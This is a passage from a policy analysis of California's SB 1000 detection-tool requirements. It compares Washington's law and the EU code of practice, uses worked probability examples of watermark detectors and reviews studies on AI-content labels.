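Of these tools, only Meta's has a documented URL option. If the Act lets the provider choose between uploads and URLs, the other providers don't need to add one. If the user chooses, as Morgan Lewis's advice to clients implies, OpenAI and Anthropic appear to be in breach, and Google may be too.

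Neither OpenAI's help page nor Anthropic's checking page describes a way to send the feedback that the Act requires providers to collect, though adding a form would be easy.

ByteDance, which owns TikTok, launched a preview checker in the summer of 2026. According to EBU Spotlight, it covers images and videos from TikTok, the video editor CapCut and several other ByteDance products, and checks for C2PA metadata and invisible watermarks. It accepts images of up to 20 megabytes and videos of up to 100 megabytes. If ByteDance's products also generate audio files, the company would need to extend the tool to audio to meet the duty.

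### One detector for several companies

Google's detector reads SynthID watermarks from Google, OpenAI, the chipmaker NVIDIA and the South Korean internet company Kakao. Google told Simons's publication that the detector would "soon" also read Apple's. A voter with the picture of the burning ballot drop box can check it for several companies' watermarks with one upload. OpenAI's page reads only SynthID watermarks from OpenAI's own tools, and Gemini reads only Google's.

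Adopting SynthID doesn't guarantee that Google's public detector will read a company's watermarks. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) lists ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, as a SynthID partner. But Simons doesn't include ElevenLabs among the companies whose watermarks the detector can read. The detector therefore may not help the grandfather who received a voice message asking for bail money if the voice was made with ElevenLabs.

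A shared watermark also gives attackers a more valuable target. Indicator and EBU Spotlight mention websites that claim to remove SynthID. If one of these sites worked on every partner's version, it would defeat checks on several companies' output.

Another provider, such as Kakao, could try to meet its own duty by putting a prominent link to Google's detector in its image generator. The detector reads Kakao's watermark and the link would be easy to find, so Kakao would meet two of SB 1000's three conditions for third-party tools. But the detector must also satisfy all the Act's criteria for tools, so Kakao would have the same problems as Google with the login and the API.

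The detector would also have to name the company whose system made a picture, because Kakao must let people assess whether its own system made it. If the detector reported only a SynthID watermark, the picture could just as well have come from Google or OpenAI.

OpenAI couldn't use Google's detector to fill its gap in checking videos. The portal accepts videos, but OpenAI's provenance signals don't cover sora-2, so there would be no watermark to find.

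The two people with the tattoo app can't take this route unless Google accepts them as a partner. They could instead attach C2PA metadata and send users to a checker that accepts any company's credentials. OpenAI's and Anthropic's pages would be poor choices because each gives a positive result only for its own company's output.

SynthID also might not meet SB 1000's requirements on standards. Its growing list of users helps Google argue that it is a "widely recognized" industry standard. But provenance data must follow specifications from a standards-setting body, and SynthID is one company's technology, so a SynthID watermark might count as an acceptable mark without being provenance data. OpenAI avoids most of this problem by also adding C2PA metadata to its images, but it lists only SynthID for audio. Meta has a weaker argument for Content Seal, which it developed for its own content.

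### Washington requires marks but no tool

In August 2026 Senator Becker told a television station that his bill had created "a global standard" and that Washington State had adopted similar legislation (Maxwell, 2026, *California, European Union Enact Laws Requiring Embedded Data on AI-Generated Images*). The Washington law has a similar marking duty, but it doesn't require a checking tool.

Washington's HB 1170 began as a close copy of California's 2024 law. An earlier version, Washington State Legislature's *2SHB 1170*, required a "provenance detection tool" with much the same rules on feedback and uploaded files. It also accepted any tool that a provider offered in order to comply with another law, so a tool offered under California's law would have met Washington's requirement.

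Some people who testified on Washington's bill warned against copying a framework that California was itself revising, according to a House report (Washington State Legislature, 2026). A Senate committee then removed the tool and latent disclosure rules, as Washington State Legislature's *Senate Bill Report* explains. The amendments also deleted the definition of "manifest". CITED was therefore describing the earlier drafts when it told California's lawmakers that Washington had copied the original approach, including visible labels.

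Governor Bob Ferguson approved Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute House Bill 1170* (2026) on 24 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 February 2027. It covers providers whose systems have more than 1,000,000 monthly users. They must include provenance data in images, video and audio as far as is "commercially and technically reasonable". The law also requires them to make the data hard to remove, which they can satisfy by using a common standard such as C2PA. Metadata alone would therefore be enough in Washington, though it probably isn't in California.

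The law may still require some way for people to read the marks, because the provenance data "must allow a user to assess" whether the provider's system created or materially altered the content. A watermark that only the provider could read would hardly allow that. A provider that uses C2PA metadata needs no checker of its own, because people can read the metadata with widely available software.

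Washington also handles small edits better than California. Its list of minor modifications is similar but covers only edits that "do not lead to significant changes to the perceived content or meaning". Turning the traffic light red in the photograph of a car crash would count as a material alteration in Washington, while California might excuse it as a change of colour.

A company that meets California's duty should need to do little more to comply with Washington's law. It will need to check the edits that California excludes but Washington does not, and prepare for a different enforcer, because only the attorney general can sue under Washington's law.

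### Europe's code asks for more than California

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated audio, images, video and text and make them "detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". It has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026).

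Article 50 doesn't expressly require a public checking tool. That requirement comes from a code of practice, which the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* describes as a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply. By 18 November, 103 organisations had signed the part for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the European Commission (2026). Midjourney and ByteDance were not on the list. They must still comply with Article 50 but have to show this another way.

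*Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) requires a signatory's detector to recognise every kind of mark the signatory uses and to show whether a result comes from metadata, a watermark or something else. The general public must have access to the detector if they may see the content. On request, the detector must also provide a digitally signed copy of the result, with a hash of the file and the time of the check. A newspaper could use this copy to prove later what the tool had reported about a picture.

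| Point | California | Washington | EU Article 50 and its code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | SB 1000 from 30 September 2026 | 1 February 2027 | 2 August 2026, or 2 December for older systems |
| Public checking tool | Required | Not required | Required of companies that sign the code |
| Text | Not covered | Not covered | Covered, but signatories may limit the detector to experts |
| Marks on images, video and audio | No set number | No set number | Usually two: signed metadata and a watermark |
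| Tests of accuracy | Not required | Not required | Required by the code |
| Checked files | Limits on personal information | No rule | Deleted immediately after the check |
| Software access | Required in addition to public access | Not required | One of several ways to supply the detector |
| URL option | Upload "or" URL | Not required | Not required |
| Fees | None allowed | No rule | Small providers may charge heavy users |

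California left open whether a detector that only reads marks is enough. Under the code it is, because signatories must let people verify content "based on the marking technique(s)" they use. Bontcheva and colleagues concluded that methods that work without marks, such as classifiers, were not yet mature enough to meet the AI Act's requirements. Signatories may add such methods and restrict the results to experts.

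In exchange, the code is much stricter about how well the marks and detector work together. Signatories must measure error rates on their own content and other people's, and test whether marks survive compression, cropping, screenshots, and printing and scanning. They must also assess deliberate attempts to remove or copy a mark. The code sets no minimum score, but a company would at least have to test for the weakness that Reuters found in Meta's checker.

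In a statement from the Office of Senator Josh Becker, the three chairs of the working group that wrote Europe's code called it "aligned" with the Californian Act. This is fair in that the two sets of rules don't seem to contradict each other. One tool could satisfy both if its provider followed the stricter rule on each point. It would delete every file, as Europe's code requires, and be free, as California requires. It would also support URLs and software access, and use both metadata and watermarks.

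None of the four companies' tools clearly does all this yet. Anthropic describes only one kind of mark for its files, while the code generally calls for two. OpenAI makes newsrooms apply for higher API limits, but under the code, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers get free access "without any restriction on the volume of requests". OpenAI could respond that the code also encourages rate limits against attacks. The results shown in its developer guide contain no hash or signature, though OpenAI may supply the signed copy in some other way. If sora-2 was still available after 2 December, its unmarked videos would be a problem in Europe too.

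The code's next deadline is 2 February 2027, when signatories must make their watermark detectors work together. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) explains that the aim is to spare people from running each provider's detector in turn, which was Alan Kyle's complaint about California's law in 2024. Signatories can choose one or more of four options:

- a standard way for software to send a file to the right company's detector
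- a "signpost" in the content that anyone can read and that indicates which detector to use
- a detector that several signatories share
- another method that works comparably well

Google's detector already looks much like the shared option. But the code requires a shared detector to be open to any other signatory, including small companies, and Google currently offers SynthID for images only through partnerships. If Google opened the scheme to meet the European deadline, small Californian developers might gain a watermark and a tool to read it. They could rely on that tool under SB 1000 only if Google also addressed the login requirement and added an API.

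## What can a user conclude from a result?

A positive result from a good mark reader is strong evidence that the provider's system processed the file, but a negative result barely changes the chance that AI made it.

### One tool and 10,000 pictures

The numbers in this example are invented. A set of 10,000 pictures contains 5,000 genuine photographs and 5,000 AI-made images, of which 2,000 come from one provider, P. The pictures have circulated online, so P's tool finds only half of P's images. Its false positive rate is 0.1%, so it wrongly attributes about eight of the other 8,000 pictures to P.

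| Source of the pictures | Number | Positive result | Negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Other AI systems | 3,000 | 3 | 2,997 |
| Genuine photographs | 5,000 | 5 | 4,995 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,008 | 8,992 |

P made 1,000 of the 1,008 pictures with a positive result, so a user who gets one can be about 99% sure that the picture came from P:

$$\frac{1{,}000}{1{,}008}\approx 0.99$$

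Before the check, the chance that a picture was AI-made was 50%. After a negative result it is still about 44%:

$$\frac{1{,}000+2{,}997}{8{,}992}\approx 0.44$$

Improving P's tool would do little to help a user rule out AI. Even if it found every one of P's images, a negative result would still leave a 37.5% chance that AI made the picture, because 3,000 images came from companies whose marks the tool doesn't look for. With the current tool, the user learns more about whether P made the picture, since a negative result lowers that chance from 20% to 11%.

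Suppose provider P offers a classifier that detects 90% of the images P generates but wrongly flags 5% of other pictures. Among 2,000 images from P and 8,000 other pictures, it would give 1,800 correct positives and 400 false ones, so a positive result would mean only about an 82% chance that P made the picture.

In general, if P made a share $\pi$ of the pictures, and the tool finds a share $s$ of P's images and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the rest, then

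$$P(\text{made by P}\mid\text{positive})=\frac{\pi s}{\pi s+(1-\pi)f}$$

The result therefore depends on how common P's images are among the pictures people check. The table shows the result if P made only 1% of those pictures instead of 20%.

| Chance after the check | Mark reader | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Positive: P made it, if P made 20% of the set | 99% | 82% |
| Positive: P made it, if P made 1% of the set | 83% | 15% |
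| Negative: P made it, if P made 20% of the set | 11% | 3% |
| Negative: any AI made it, if P made 20% of the set | 44% | 39% |

The classifier is much better at ruling P out than at showing that P made a picture. When P's images are rare, most of the classifier's positive results are wrong. A user seldom knows what share of pictures P made, but can make a rough guess. For example, a holiday photograph sent by the user's sister is much less likely to come from an image generator than a dramatic picture posted by an anonymous account.

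A single false positive rate is also a simplification, because a classifier such as OpenAI's may wrongly identify other companies' AI images as OpenAI's more often than it does photographs.

### Trying ten tools

A voter who gets a negative result from one company's tool may try the next. Each extra check gives a genuine photograph another chance to trigger a false alarm. If ten tools make their mistakes independently, the chance of at least one false alarm is

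$$1-(1-0.05)^{10}\approx 0.40$$

when each tool has a 5% false positive rate, and

$$1-(1-0.001)^{10}\approx 0.01$$

when each has a rate of 0.1%. Someone who tries ten classifiers and believes any positive result will therefore wrongly reject about two in five genuine photographs. With ten good mark readers, the figure is one in a hundred.

Real tools may not make errors independently. Two classifiers trained on similar pictures will tend to make the same mistakes, so together they will falsely flag fewer photographs than independent tools would, but both may flag the same photograph. A user shouldn't count matching results from two such tools as independent evidence.

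Ten negative results are also less reassuring than a user might expect. Suppose that ten companies made all 5,000 AI images in the set, and that each company's tool finds half of that company's images. About 2,500 AI images will pass every check, along with about 4,950 photographs, so a picture that passes all ten still has about a one in three chance of being AI-made.

### What a correct positive leaves open

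The 0.1% rate covers only the tool's mistakes. It leaves out genuine pictures that carry P's mark because someone ran them through P's system, either to brighten them or, as the Assembly committee feared, to make them look fake.

Suppose people had done this to 2% of the 8,000 pictures that P didn't make, and the copies in the set still carry the mark. The tool would correctly report a mark in 160 pictures whose scenes P's system did not invent. Counting those and the eight false alarms, P would have generated 1,000 of the 1,168 positives from scratch, or about 86%. The share could be much lower for embarrassing photographs of politicians, because more people have a reason to mark them.

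A case from October 2026 shows that a positive result can be hard to interpret. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found that Google's detector had described five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said they weren't. Google updated the tool after the investigation. In a dispute like this, the detector may have reported a watermark that wasn't there, or someone may have used an AI feature to tidy up a real photograph, perhaps without thinking of it as AI. A user can't tell which happened from the words "made or edited".

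Simons wrote that a SynthID watermark "almost guarantees" that AI generated a file. That is too strong, because AI editing tools can also add the watermark, whether someone used them to remove a litter bin or add a crowd.

A message made with AI can still be true. Suppose a county elections office uses an image generator to make a poster with the correct polling hours. If a tool identifies the poster as AI-generated, that result is accurate, but a voter who ignores the poster because of it could miss the vote.

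### How people interpret labels and missing labels

Senator Becker argued that visible labels make unlabelled content look authentic and labelled content look suspect, and this was one reason SB 1000 dropped the optional label. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct recent test of this idea.

An April 2025 survey included 1,354 people, about half in the United States and half in the European Union. Each person saw 24 simulated social media posts and judged whether the claim in each was true. Half of the posts had AI-generated images and half had human-made ones, and half of each kind made a true claim.

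The researchers randomly divided the participants into three groups. The first saw no labels, the second saw a correct "AI-Generated" label on every AI image, and the third saw labels that were wrong for a third of the images. The table compares the two groups that saw labels with the group that did not.

| Image | Claim | Effect of having labels on the site |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | False | More people correctly rejected it |
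| AI-generated | True | Fewer people believed it |
| Human-made | False | More people wrongly believed it |
| Human-made | True | No clear difference |

The labels helped only slightly. Participants correctly rejected false claims with AI images 84.9% of the time when the image was labeled and 82.1% when it was not.

To measure how well people told true claims from false ones overall, the researchers calculated

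$$d'=z(H)-z(F)$$

where $H$ is the share of true claims a person accepted, $F$ is the share of false claims they accepted, and $z$ converts each share into a position on a normal curve. Someone who can't tell the two apart scores zero. The average was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. At the participants' average level of caution, this is roughly the difference between accepting 41% of true claims and 24% of false ones, and accepting 40% and 25%. Labels therefore made people very slightly worse at the task.

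These results support both parts of Becker's concern, though the effects are modest. The results also depend on the mix of posts. Labels would probably do better on a site where AI images mostly accompany false claims, because users who distrusted a labelled image would then usually be right. The participants came from an online recruitment service and did not represent the general public. The researchers also had to write their own captions for the true posts with AI images, because they couldn't find enough real ones.

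The third group's situation is the closest to what happens when a picture loses its mark. People in this group still relied on the labels, even though a third of the labels were wrong, so they were more likely to believe a false claim when its AI image had no label. An attacker could exploit this by removing the mark before posting the picture.

Of the participants who saw labels, 75.7% wanted them on real platforms. But even in the group where every label was correct, 67.3% thought they had noticed AI images without one. When the researchers asked which error was worse, 33.6% chose a missing label on an AI image, 17.4% chose a false label on a human-made image, and 47.5% considered them equally bad. In earlier discussions with 18 people, one group worried that false labels on historical photographs could make people doubt events such as the Holocaust.

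Earlier research found a similar effect with warnings on disputed content. When only some items carry a warning, people find the others more credible, and *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reports that this happens even after researchers explain the labelling policy. But those warnings concern whether content is true, not whether AI made it. Höltervennhoff and colleagues note that an earlier experiment with AI labels on news headlines found no such effect on headlines without labels. The effect seems likely for pictures, but one survey isn't enough to confirm it.

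People may also make assumptions about unlabelled content for reasons unrelated to a labelling policy. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) found that, without labels, people tended to think humans had made the artworks they liked, whether or not this was true.

Experiments with text suggest that a label can change what people think of a message without making it less persuasive. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports an experiment on a random, representative sample of British adults. Half saw an article with an AI label and half saw it without one. The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy but had limited wider effects.

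*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing about its author. The labels made no significant difference to how much the message changed people's views.

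Earlier research summarized in *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) found that labels about AI origin and labels warning that a post may mislead both reduced belief in misleading posts. But origin labels alone had little effect on whether people intended to engage with a post, and warnings were better suited to discouraging people from sharing misinformation. A tool that reports only a file's origin can't give such a warning.

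All these experiments put labels beside the content, whereas people use a checking tool when they already have doubts. A negative result could mislead them more than a missing label does, because it looks like an answer to their question, or less, if the tool explains what it looked for. It would help to settle this if researchers showed people realistic tool results and asked what they concluded.

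SB 1000 also doesn't solve the problem of missing labels, though large platforms will soon have to show notices of their own. For now, labels depend heavily on the platform and the person posting. In February 2026, Young and colleagues shared an image with Content Credentials on several platforms. LinkedIn displayed the credentials automatically, but in their examples from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, a label appeared after the user chose to add one.

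Someone who wants to show that a photograph is genuine needs a record of where it came from, such as a camera's signed credentials. A negative result from an AI company's tool is a poor substitute. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) similarly argues that provenance systems can raise confidence in verified content even though they can't label everything else.

But even a genuine record can mislead users. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), a research review, warns that viewers may mistake a credible record for proof that the content is true. Ziv (2026), in *Why AI Watermarks and Detectors Could Backfire*, likewise fears false confidence in content marked as genuine. For example, a three-year-old photograph of a fire in another state could have a valid camera signature and a false caption.

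### How the tools word their results

The Act doesn't prescribe how a tool must word its results, and companies explain negative results quite differently.

| Tool | What the company says a negative result means |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's page and API | The tool found no OpenAI signals, but an OpenAI tool could still have processed the file |
| Google's SynthID Detector | The tool found no confident signal, which does not entirely rule out AI |
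| Google's Gemini app | Google AI did not create or edit the file, but another AI system could have |

The explanation for the SynthID Detector comes from Google's FAQ, as reported in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026). The explanation for Gemini comes from Google's help page *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*.

The Gemini wording is the hardest to defend. The page says that a picture without a detected watermark "wasn't created or edited by Google AI", but it also says that a watermark may become undetectable after many alterations and that small edits may not carry a detectable one.

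In tests by Google's researchers, SynthID-O survived even harsh editing 99.7% of the time. If P's tool did as well in the invented example, only about one in 1,400 pictures with a negative result would have come from P, so the statement would almost always be right. That holds only if every picture from P had a watermark to begin with. Pictures made before a company adopted the watermark don't have one, and neither do pictures too plain to hold one.

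The SynthID Detector's explanation is more accurate, but "not entirely" still suggests that AI use is unlikely, although the chance of it was 44% in the invented example. Google is clearer on the detector's front page, where it writes that the tool "is not a general AI detector". Google also advises users to collect more than one piece of evidence before deciding.

OpenAI's wording fits the evidence best. OpenAI lists reasons its tool might miss OpenAI content, and its developer guide warns against treating a negative result as proof that a person made the content.

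OpenAI's API returns "not detected" when another company signed the record, when the record is invalid, and when there is no record. A separate field shows which case applies. Checking it is useful for a newsroom because a valid record from a camera maker is useful evidence, while an invalid record is not.

OpenAI has also made its explanation of positive results more cautious. An early version of its help page said that if the tool found a signal, the image "was generated by OpenAI tools". A later version changed this to "generated by, or exported from" them. The current page says an OpenAI tool "likely processed" the content, which allows for retouched photographs and occasional errors.

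Google's wording for positive results is less consistent. Its help page for Gemini says that a watermark means Google's AI created or edited "all or part" of a picture or video. But a launch image of the SynthID Detector, reproduced in GadgetBond's *Google opens SynthID Detector to everyone* (2026), shows the result "This media was made with Google AI." A user who sees only the second message could easily conclude that a lightly edited photograph is entirely AI-generated.

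A better negative result might read: "We found no mark from our systems. Pictures often lose these marks when people share them, and we don't check for other companies' AI. You can't tell from this result whether the picture is real." This explanation should appear with the result, because few people will read a help page after uploading a picture. Even then, it may not be enough, because people trusted items without warnings even after researchers had explained the policy to them.
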